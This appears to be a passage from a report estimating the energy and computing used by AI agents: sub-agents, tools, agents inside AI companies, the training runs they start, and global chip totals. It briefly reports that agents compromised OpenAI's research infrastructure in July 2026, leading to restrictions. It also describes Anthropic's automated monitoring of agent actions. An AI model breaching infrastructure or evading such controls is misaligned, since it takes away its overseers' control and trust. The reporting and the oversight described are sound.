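The sub-agent uses about nine times as much energy as the skill text under Couch's coefficients, and almost 100 times as much under the measured ones. The sub-agent generates output, which takes relatively more energy under the measured coefficients, while the skill text is all input. Whether long tool lists and skills matter for energy depends on the same unsettled ratio between input and output energy that had the largest effect on the per-token estimates.

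Unused skills can add more tokens than a skill the agent uses, because their descriptions are in the context from the start. Fifty descriptions of 100 tokens each would add 50,000 tokens over ten calls, compared with 32,000 for the skill the agent loads. A statistic on people who use skills would not reflect the fifty descriptions.

Loading a skill also takes a model call to request it. Using Couch's coefficients, the extra output and rereading in this example use about 3 watt-hours, slightly more than the skill text itself.

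However, good instructions can save work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent that tested a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time. A longer description might therefore lower a session's total token count even though it adds tokens to every call.

### Sub-agents and the multiple over chat

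The system in that account answers research questions. A lead agent plans the work and launches sub-agents, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent can then launch more sub-agents. When it has enough material, a separate agent matches the claims to their sources.

Anthropic found that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If the lead agent uses as many tokens as a single agent would, the sub-agents use the other 11/15, or 73 percent. In the ticket-sorter session, the narrow count covered only 21 percent of the tokens. The narrow count could therefore cover most of the tokens in research systems but only a small share in ordinary coding.

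The number of sub-agents depends partly on a written rule. Early versions launched as many as 50 for simple questions, so Anthropic added guidelines to the lead agent's instructions:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 sub-agents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 sub-agents | No number given |

A comparison takes between 20 and 60 tool calls under these guidelines. A small change to the instructions could change the narrow count a lot, even if people's requests stayed the same.

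Some of the extra tokens go to repeated work. When the lead agent gave vague instructions, several sub-agents ran the same searches, similar to the repeated file lookups that Cho and colleagues found in coding systems. But the extra tokens also improved results. On Anthropic's internal test, the multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance.

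The 15-fold multiple is a poor basis for a general estimate. It comes from one company's data in June 2025, and it is unclear from the account whether it includes cached tokens or how long the chats were. People also presumably give agents harder questions than they ask in a chat. Bai and colleagues found a multiple of about 1,200 between a coding agent's task and a multi-round chat about code, 300 times Anthropic's figure for single agents. Both figures may be correct for their own tasks, but using one in place of the other would greatly change a daily total.

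The number of tokens in a chat also varies widely. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Those two kinds of chat differ by a factor of at least 15, which is as large as the multiple between chats and multi-agent systems. Agent sessions also use larger models more often. Opus, Anthropic's larger model, served 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of conversations in the chat application and Cowork, an agent for office work. Because larger models use more energy per token, a multiple in tokens probably understates the multiple in energy, though heavier caching in agent sessions has the opposite effect.

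*Where Should Agents Live?* (Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the energy used by single agents and teams of agents on a benchmark of repairing faults in telecommunications networks. With one small model, teams used up to 23.9 times as much energy as a single agent, and with another, up to 4.0 times as much. The teams didn't consistently repair more faults.

The same researchers measured how energy use grows with the size of a team in which every agent reads every other agent's messages. With 256 requests processed together on an A100 chip, two agents used about 130 joules per query and thirty used about 4,400, or 34 times the energy for 15 times as many agents. If the agents don't read one another's messages, energy use should grow only in proportion to their number. Anthropic's sub-agents report to a lead agent, which puts them closer to this case. An estimate based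 on the number of sub-agents therefore also needs to account for how much of one another's text they read.

### Energy used by tools and retrieval

Token counts leave out the tools themselves. Fortuna and colleagues include them in a formula for the energy of a whole job:

*E*<sub>job</sub> = (1 + *γ*) × (Σ*E*<sub>call</sub> + Σ*E*<sub>tool</sub> + Σ*E*<sub>ret</sub> + *E*<sub>tx</sub>).

Here *E*<sub>call</sub> is the energy of a model call, *E*<sub>tool</sub> that of running a tool, *E*<sub>ret</sub> that of a retrieval, and *E*<sub>tx</sub> that of sending messages between agents on different machines. The factor *γ* covers the software that coordinates the job. For a tool that computes something, the formula uses

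*E*<sub>tool</sub> = operations × *P* / (*η* × *Π*),

where *P* is the chip's power, *Π* its peak speed in operations per second, and *η* the fraction of that speed it achieves. For a tool that fetches data, it uses the energy of moving the data over the network.

*Retrieval* means searching a collection of documents by meaning. A small model turns the query into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the software looks for the stored vectors closest to it. The energy is

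*E*<sub>ret</sub> = *β* × *N* × *p* × *P* / (*η* × *Π*) + *α* × *d* × log *M*.

The first term is for the small model, which has *N* parameters, reads *p* query tokens and performs *β* ≈ 2 operations per parameter per token. The second term is for the search through *M* vectors of *d* numbers each, where *α* is the energy of one operation. The logarithm applies to an approximate search with an index. An exact search compares the query with every vector, so its energy grows in proportion to *M*.

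With 300 million parameters, the small model performs 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations on a 100-token query. On an H100, that takes about 0.6 joules under Epoch AI's assumptions about speed and power. Reading the retrieved text takes far more energy. If the search returns 1,280 tokens, processing them as fresh input takes about 43 joules of GPU energy using the coefficients Cho and colleagues measured, and about 1,800 joules using Couch's.

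Fortuna and colleagues calculated the energy used by an example job with four agents, one retrieval of that size and one tool call. They assumed the token counts and measured only the energy of model calls. The whole job took 0.0162 joules per bit of useful output, of which the model calls took 0.0146. Most of the difference is the 10 percent allowance for coordination, which leaves about 1 percent for the tool and the retrieval together. Sending messages between agents took less than 0.25 percent of the energy, even over a 5G network.

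A tool that runs a program can use much more. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, the coding agents' GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model generated text and about 150 while a tool ran. But the machine's total power generally stayed high during tool calls, because the processor was busy with commands and tests. GPU readings alone missed about 44 percent of the machine's energy. *ProgRouter* (2026) leaves out the energy of the processor, memory, storage and network as negligible.

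The 44 percent still includes all the energy used outside the GPUs while the model was generating text, so it is not the energy of tools. It also comes from a machine with one agent, whereas in a commercial data centre other users' requests would occupy the GPUs while a tool ran.

The highest figure for tool use is a share of time, not energy. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that tools running on the processor took up to 88 percent of the total time in tool-heavy workloads. If the processor drew 100 watts while tools ran (an invented figure) and the GPUs drew 800 watts for the other 12 percent of the time, the tools would account for 48 percent of the energy, leaving out idle power. Tools might therefore use between 1 percent and about 90 percent as much energy as the model calls, though the high end applies only to unusual workloads.

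The energy a tool call uses may also change during a session. Earlier work cited in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found that agents begin by reading and exploring and later shift to running and writing. A ten-second file read that draws 20 watts of processor power uses 0.06 watt-hours, about 4 percent of the 1.5 watt-hours that a 25,000-token model call uses at the central estimate of 60 watt-hours per million tokens. A ten-minute test run at 100 watts also appears in the log as one tool call, but it uses 17 watt-hours, 11 times as much as the model call.

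Much of this energy doesn't pass through an AI company's electricity meter. When Claude Code or Codex runs a command on a developer's laptop, the laptop supplies the power. Cloud agents may run their tools on separate servers, and the central estimate excludes these because it covers only the servers that run the model.

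## Agents inside AI companies and the training runs they start

At an AI company, an agent's command may run on a cluster of data-centre chips rather than a laptop, and it may start a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how much their own staff use agents. Those figures allow a rough estimate of the energy used by the agents' model calls. There is much less evidence on the training runs that agents start, which may use more energy than the agents themselves.

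### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex generated 99.8 percent of the company's weekly output tokens in June. For the average employee, the share was just over 85 percent. The two figures differ because heavy users count for more in the company-wide share. Suppose one employee generates a million output tokens, half of them with Codex, and another generates a billion, 99.9 percent with Codex. The average of their shares is 75 percent, but Codex generates 99.85 percent of their combined tokens.

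The 99.8 percent figure doesn't measure volume, since it could be the same whether the company generates a million tokens a week or a trillion. It also seems to cover only Codex and ChatGPT, which would leave out the text that models generate during training and testing.

Running time is a more useful measure. By June 2026, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of Codex work in a day, spread across several agents. That takes two or three agents running around the clock, or seven or eight running for eight hours. Use grew fastest among researchers, whose median output tokens rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department.

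OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's whole research organisation used an average of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday, including sub-agents' hours. These figures measure how long the agents ran, not how long a person would have taken to do the same work.

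In the same OpenAI report, the median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Both figures are based on the API prices an outside customer would pay, not on what the computing costs OpenAI. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The records cover most of their agent use.

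Most of the rise in spending came between June and late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart, in which the median researcher's spending was near zero in February, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the steep climb from late July began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model costs more per token than its predecessors, part of the climb reflects higher prices rather than more computing.

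### From a median and a percentile to a total

As with the sessions in developers' logs, multiplying the median by the number of researchers would give too low a total. The two published figures do set a minimum for the average. If half of the researchers spend at least $600 and a tenth spend at least $7,000, the average is at least

0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940.

They set no maximum, since the top tenth could spend any amount above $7,000. Going further requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. A common choice for quantities with a few very large values is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of spending follows a bell curve. Its spread *σ* follows from the two figures, and the average follows from *σ*:

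*σ* = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.92

average = $600 × e<sup>*σ*²/2</sup> ≈ $3,800.

On this assumption the top tenth of researchers account for about three quarters of all spending.

The running time provides a partial check. At 24.8 agent-hours per researcher, an average of $940 works out at $38 per agent-hour, and $3,800 at about $150. In the session logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, a request took 4.3 minutes and about nine model calls on average, or roughly 120 calls per hour of agent work. At 203,000 tokens per call and $0.73 per million tokens, an hour of agent work uses about 25 million tokens and costs about $18. OpenAI's researchers may well use more expensive models than those developers did, but $150 is about eight times that hourly cost, which seems like a lot, so the true average is probably closer to $940 than to $3,800.

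The next table converts these amounts to energy at Couch's 75.5 watt-hours per dollar.

| OpenAI's research organisation, August 2026 | Dollars a day | Kilowatt-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 600 | 45 |
| Lowest possible average | 940 | 71 |
| Average if spending is lognormal | 3,800 | 290 |
| 90th percentile | 7,000 | 530 |

The conversion is as uncertain as the energy coefficients, which could be off by a factor of five or six in either direction, so the median researcher might use anywhere from 8 to 230 kilowatt-hours. It also assumes that the ratio of price to energy use is the same for OpenAI's models as for the Anthropic model Couch used. The estimate of 45 kilowatt-hours is still about 15 times Hausfather's daily average.

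Energy use can also be estimated from running time, without using prices. At the central estimate of 60 watt-hours per million tokens, an hour of agent work at the pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs uses about 1.5 kilowatt-hours, so 24.8 hours use about 37 kilowatt-hours. That is about half the lowest possible average in the table, a small gap given the uncertainty in both methods.

OpenAI doesn't say how many people work in its research organisation. If it had 1,000 researchers, a number made up for illustration, multiplying by the median would give 45 megawatt-hours a day. Multiplying by the two averages would give 71 and 290 megawatt-hours a day, equivalent to steady draws of about 3 and 12 megawatts.

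### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic's published number is a count of agents. The company said in a September 2026 post that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000. The count covers only the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so it leaves out agents that staff run elsewhere.

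Thirty thousand agents running all day make 720,000 agent-hours. At 1.5 kilowatt-hours each, they would use 1,080 megawatt-hours a day, a steady 45 megawatts.

This is probably too high, because a running agent may be waiting for a test to finish, a training run to produce results or a person to reply. According to the same post, Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Over 31 days, 30,000 agents run for a total of 22.3 million hours, so each made about 45 decisions an hour. If a decision is a tool call, and agents make 1.2 tool calls per model call, as in Zhu and colleagues' logs, each agent made about 37 model calls an hour, less than a third of the rate in those logs.

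The daily energy can then be calculated from the decisions instead of the hours:

(1 billion ÷ 31) ÷ 1.2 × 203,000 tokens × 60 Wh per million tokens ≈ 330 MWh.

This is a steady draw of about 14 megawatts. The estimate is better than the 45-megawatt one because it starts from counted events. It is low, though, because Anthropic's figure is "more than a billion". It also rests on assumptions about the size of a call and the meaning of "decision". Uncertainty in energy per token alone gives a range of about 2 to 70 megawatts.

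Monitoring the agents takes computing too. According to Mint, every action goes through an automated monitor before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. A separate system checks agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. Agents' actions trigger these checks without the agents requesting them, as with the automatic condensing of a long Codex conversation, so the checks belong in the middle count and not the narrow one. If the first monitor is a language model that reads 2,000 fresh tokens per decision (an invented figure), Couch's coefficient for fresh input gives a power draw of about 1 megawatt.

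Most news reports on the post opened with a different figure, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. On Epoch AI's scale, which Anthropic used, an AI system leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic measured this from internal records such as Slack messages. The figure is a share of work and doesn't show how much computing that work took. A task that Claude leads could be a small change to a web page or an experiment on a thousand chips.

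### Who starts a training run

The estimates so far cover only the model calls that agents make. Some of those calls start training runs, which can last from minutes on one chip to months on thousands. Whether a run counts as commissioned compute depends on what the model contributed, and AI models contribute to training in three different ways.

A researcher may choose the model, data and settings for a training run, then ask a coding agent to launch it. The agent's command is the immediate trigger, so the run belongs in all three counts. This is consistent but awkward, because the same work on the same chips would not count if the researcher had typed the command. A run on 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10.5 megawatts at the 1,050 watts per chip that Epoch AI assumes for average use. Having an agent launch that one run would add almost as much to the narrow count as all of Anthropic's internal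 agents add to the broad count.

Repairs create the same difficulty. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging flag responsible by changing one setting at a time, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. If an agent also restarts the jobs after such a repair, it directly triggers all the training that follows, even though people planned every run. The narrow count should therefore list human-specified runs separately, so that a change in who starts runs isn't mistaken for a change in how much agents decide.

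An agent may also form a hypothesis, change the training code to test it, launch the run and use the result to choose the next one. Such runs are the clearest case for the narrow count. A human usually chose the overall problem, but nobody asked for the particular run, and it wouldn't exist in that form without the agent's decision.

*Reinforcement learning* is the hardest case to classify. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the tasks involve tools, each attempt is an agent session, often inside a *container*, an isolated environment where the model can run commands. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the container service used for training and restored it with more restrictions.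 Its reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted, which suggests that tool-using attempts had accounted for a large part of that compute.

The training software starts each attempt by giving the model a task, so the first model call follows neither a human message nor the model's own output. Later calls follow tool results, as in an ordinary session. In an attempt with 30 calls, the middle count therefore includes the last 29. It excludes the computing used to adjust the weights, because the program a human launched does this whatever the model writes.

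| Computing | Narrow count | Middle count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run that a human specified and an agent started | Yes, on its own line | Yes | Yes |
| Experiment that an agent designed and started | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attempt in human-launched reinforcement learning: first call | No | No | Yes |
| Same attempt: calls after tool results | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same attempt: sub-agents that the model launches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
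| Adjustment of the weights in a human-launched run | No | No | No |

There is still a good argument for keeping reinforcement-learning attempts out of the main total. Chips generate the attempts by inference, but the attempts are part of a training run, so an industry total for inference may well omit them. Counting them in the agents' computing but not in the industry total would inflate the agents' share. Also, people decide how many attempts a run will include, not the model. The attempts are best reported separately, next to the middle count. But if an agent designs and launches the whole reinforcement-learning run, all of it belongs in the narrow count, including the weight adjustments.

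OpenAI's data illustrate how much human decisions determine the amount of computing that agents commission. On 7 August the company imposed security restrictions on Astra. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips before the restrictions and about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only 2 percent.

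### Experiments that agents have run

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a forum. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, and designed every experiment themselves.

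The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic notes that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

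The cost comes to $22.50 per agent-hour, close to the $18 from developers' session logs. The energy used depends on what the money bought, and in its account Anthropic doesn't separate spending on the agents' tokens from spending on training models. If all the money went on tokens at list price, Couch's factor gives 1.4 megawatt-hours. Spent entirely on renting H100s at an assumed $2 an hour, it would have paid for 9,000 chip-hours, which use about 9.5 megawatt-hours. A dollar spent on chips can therefore buy about seven times as much electricity as a dollar spent on tokens, so converting a research budget at the token rate would underestimate the energy wherever agents train models.

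Agents can also do this kind of work on a very small scale. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an open-source project from 2026, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on a single GPU, keeps the change if the result improves, and then tries again. In eight hours it can do nearly 100 runs, using about 8 kilowatt-hours if the GPU is an H100. That is a lot of experiments, but they use less than a fifth of the energy that the median OpenAI researcher's agents use in a day.

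Tests of new models include similar loops. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, so the test consists largely of training runs that Claude starts. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic doesn't say how much computing the test takes.

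The same skill can reduce the computing that training needs. Code that runs 52 times as fast does 52 chip-hours of work in one, but the total saving will be smaller if researchers use the time saved to run more experiments. Gains of that size are unlikely in large production runs, which start from code that engineers have already tuned.

Public benchmarks of this work include RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and MLE-bench, which takes its tasks from past machine-learning competitions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has proposed a new way to summarise how well agents do on such optimisation problems (METR 2026). Benchmarks can show that agents are able to run training experiments, but not how often they do so at work. METR warns that reports of AI contributions to research, such as the examples from companies, favour successes, and that it is hard to judge how large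 the contributions are relative to human effort. The nine-agent project may therefore be typical of what agents can do on a well-defined problem but not of how they use a company's chips.

### More experiments and more monitoring

OpenAI reports that, in ordinary research work, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and August was the highest month since records began in January 2025. Codex use also became more widespread, but OpenAI cautions that its available compute grew significantly over the same period. If the number of chips per researcher doubled, researchers could run twice as many experiments without any help from agents.

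OpenAI's trend doesn't separate experiments launched by people from those launched by agents, or show how large the experiments were. It is also an average over active experimenters only, so it could fall while the total rose if agents made it easy for people who had never run an experiment to run one each.

In January 2026, most of the agent tokens in OpenAI's research organisation went to writing research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of output tokens. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities, and it suggests that people specified most of the runs its agents start. But a decision takes few tokens to write down, so planning's small share is weak evidence of how many decisions agents make.

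Monitoring a run usually takes little computing compared with the run. Suppose an agent checks a job on 64 H100s every ten minutes for a day and reads 50,000 tokens each time. A five-minute cache would expire between checks, so all 7.2 million tokens would be fresh input, and processing them would use 2.8 kilowatt-hours by Couch's coefficient. The job would use about 1,600 kilowatt-hours. The agent would affect energy use mainly through what it did after a check, such as stopping a failed run early or restarting a crashed one.

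METR also studied how agents affect research in an 11-week outside assessment of Anthropic, with access to the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Much of the gain came from people using AI models as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. More work by agents can therefore speed up research without training compute growing correspondingly faster, so research progress is a poor measure of how much computing agents start.

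### A bound on agent-started training

No AI company appears to have published what share of its training compute goes to runs that agents start. METR may have seen relevant data at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

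This is a general problem with evidence on automated research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could track, such as the capital share of research spending. A rising capital share would indicate that a company was spending more on things like chips relative to staff, but not who launched the jobs on those chips. To track that, a company could have its job scheduler record whether a person or an agent submitted each run.

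Without such records, the amount can only be bounded:

agent-started training = research compute × share of experiments started by agents × their relative size.

*Relative size* is the average computing per agent-started experiment divided by the average for all experiments. It matters as much as the share, because experiments vary widely in size. Suppose agents start 1,000 experiments of 8 chip-hours each, and people start one run on 10,000 chips for 30 days. Agents then account for 99.9 percent of the experiments but only 0.1 percent of the computing.

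The following table applies the formula to every 100 megawatts of research computing, with invented values for the two unknowns.

| Assumption | Share of experiments | Relative size | Agent-started training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a minority of runs, nearly all small | 20% | 0.05 | 1 MW |
| Agents start most runs, people start the largest | 60% | 0.25 | 15 MW |
| Agents start almost everything, including many large runs | 90% | 0.55 | 50 MW |

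Anthropic's data on safety research supply a rough check. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing the company used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. If the AI-driven research is part of the total, and makes up a share *x* of its computing, then

6% = *x* × 12% + (1 − *x*) × *h*,

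where *h* is the safety share of all the other research. Since *h* can't be negative, *x* can't be more than half, or about 57 percent if rounding worked in its favour. A value of 3 percent for *h* would make *x* a third, and 5 percent would make it a seventh.

This limit applies to one company in one week, and "AI-driven" doesn't mean quite the same as agent-started. The category probably leaves out runs that people designed and agents only launched, which would make the agent-started share higher. It may also include the agents' own model calls, which aren't training. Even so, the limit makes it unlikely that most of Anthropic's research computing in July went to work that agents designed. Fifteen percent is a reasonable working value for the share that agents start, with a range of 1 to 50 percent.

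If Anthropic used 500 megawatts for research (an invented figure, about half the minimum capacity that Josh You of Epoch AI gave Couch), agent-started training would draw 75 megawatts under this loose bound, with a range from 5 to 250. By the estimate above, its 30,000 agents' model calls draw about 14 megawatts. Training could therefore be the largest part of the narrow count inside an AI company, even though it adds no tokens to the agents' logs.

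Most of that electricity might have been used even without agents. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the company's reinforcement-learning chips stayed almost fully allocated because researchers found other uses for them. If agents stopped launching experiments, people would probably use most of the freed capacity for their own runs.

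## Total AI computing and total tokens

To calculate agents' share of AI computing, we need the total, which nobody measures directly. We can estimate it by counting chips, adding up the token figures that companies announce, or working backwards from revenue. Each method covers a somewhat different set of work.

### What "total AI inference" includes

The narrowest total of AI computing covers only language models. A wider one adds models that generate images, video and sound. The widest covers every job on an AI chip, including running the models that choose which advert or video to show someone. Meta and Google run large recommendation models, but nobody bills for them by the token, so they appear in counts of chips but not tokens.

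Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters. At the end of 2025, Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running. Its AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, used around half of them, and the other 0.8 million or so mostly ranked posts and adverts. Google used about 0.7 million for internal work outside its lab, Google DeepMind, such as advertising, search, maps and translation. Together, the two companies used about 1.5 million outside their labs, not far below OpenAI's total.

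Both splits are uncertain. Epoch AI calls its figure for Meta "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but some of that spending was unrelated to AI, so the statement doesn't determine the split.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents used 1 million of the 3 million H100-equivalents that run language models, or 33 percent. Including another 1.5 million that run recommendation systems in the total would cut the agents' share to 22 percent, though they would be doing the same work. The language-model total is the better match for token records, but chip data can't isolate it cleanly because Epoch AI has no rule for separating language models from image and video models within a lab.

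### Chips in operation and who uses them

Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its advertised speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The result is the capacity a developer has available, whether rented or owned. Epoch AI doesn't model how busy the chips are.

The OpenAI estimate is the firmest of the large ones because OpenAI disclosed its data-centre power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that these figures most likely refer to the peak draw of the computing equipment, without cooling. It then divides each year's added power among chip types in proportion to Nvidia's sales at the time, allowing for a delay of up to two quarters between sale and use. An H100 with its share of the server and network needs about 1,450 watts. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s,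 so a megawatt supports roughly 690 H100s or enough GB200s to equal 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's mix of chips works out at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from its reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives 1.64 million.

The table shows the same source's estimates for five developers, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column uses a world total of 16 million.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Share of world |
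|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 4% |
| All five | 1.46 | 6.14 | – | 38% |

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the world total. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were not yet fully installed. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, 16 million were running, and if they take two quarters, 12 million were. OpenAI's share is then 11 or 14.5 percent, which is the basis for Epoch AI's estimate of 10 to 15 percent. The five developers together probably had less than half. Dividing their 6.14 million by 12 million gives 51 percent, but the longer delay would also lower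 the estimates for Google and Meta, which are based on chips sold.

Anthropic's figure is less reliable than OpenAI's because it rests on 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, a number from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about a competitor. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, yet the memo puts its capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. The mismatch may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Some physical evidence supports the memo. Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a second site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably used held another 200,000.

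The rows also differ in which cloud services they include. Anthropic pays for the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own customers, so its row includes those chips. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, so its row probably leaves them out. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. An agent that calls an OpenAI model through Microsoft may therefore be using chips counted under "rest of the world".

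The rest is large, about 10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI doesn't fully break it down, but suggests it probably goes to smaller language-model companies, open models, recommendation, image and sound generation, biology and robotics. Many agents run on open models, so the denominator has to include more than the five developers' chips.

These numbers are all for the end of 2025, and capacity has grown fast since then. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In May Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects the world's stock to roughly triple in 2026, as it did in 2025, which would mean roughly 40 million H100-equivalents in operation by the end of October. If the five developers also kept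 growing at their 2025 pace, they would now have about half of that.

### How much of the capacity serves users

OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 computing budget, roughly $8 billion, on research and development, and the other half on running models for customers. Each half was equivalent to close to 900,000 H100s at the end of the year.

Anthropic hasn't published a split, but Epoch AI's estimates imply one. Claude on other companies' clouds brought in around 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's inference revenue and took roughly 10 percent of its computing. If a dollar of revenue needs about the same computing on either route, all inference took

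10% ÷ 0.25 = 40% to 10% ÷ 0.20 = 50%

of the total. Epoch AI says separately that most of Anthropic's 2025 computing bill went to research and training, which agrees with the lower end.

The evidence for Google DeepMind is more limited. Alphabet reports a cost line that mainly covers shared AI research, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence that DeepMind uses about 1 million H100-equivalents for research. That would leave 0.6 million, or 37 percent, for running Gemini. A reasonable estimate is that the leading developers use 40 to 50 percent of their computing for inference, with DeepMind perhaps a little lower. This estimate can't be extended to the other 10 million H100-equivalents, because a company that only hosts open models uses almost all its computing for inference.

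The research half combines final training runs with experiments. It includes reinforcement-learning attempts and training started by agents, so measuring agents' share of inference alone leaves both out of the agents' total.

### The electricity behind the chips

OpenAI's fleet has about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment. At that ratio, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents needed about 18 gigawatts at full power. If the chips drew 70 percent of that on average, as Epoch AI assumed for ChatGPT, and buildings added 15 percent, average power use was about 14.5 gigawatts, or 350 gigawatt-hours a day. With 12 million H100-equivalents in operation, the total was about 260 gigawatt-hours a day. Older chips need more power for the same computing, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

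The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. By this rough calculation, AI chips at the end of 2025 drew almost a third as much power as all data centres averaged in 2024.

Power use grows more slowly than computing because each generation of chips does more computing per watt. OpenAI's power use tripled in 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold. If the same ratio holds worldwide, a threefold rise in H100-equivalents takes about 2.25 times the power. Ten months at that pace would bring power use to around 28 gigawatts in October 2026, or nearly 700 gigawatt-hours a day for all AI work, including training and recommendation.

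### The token totals that companies announce

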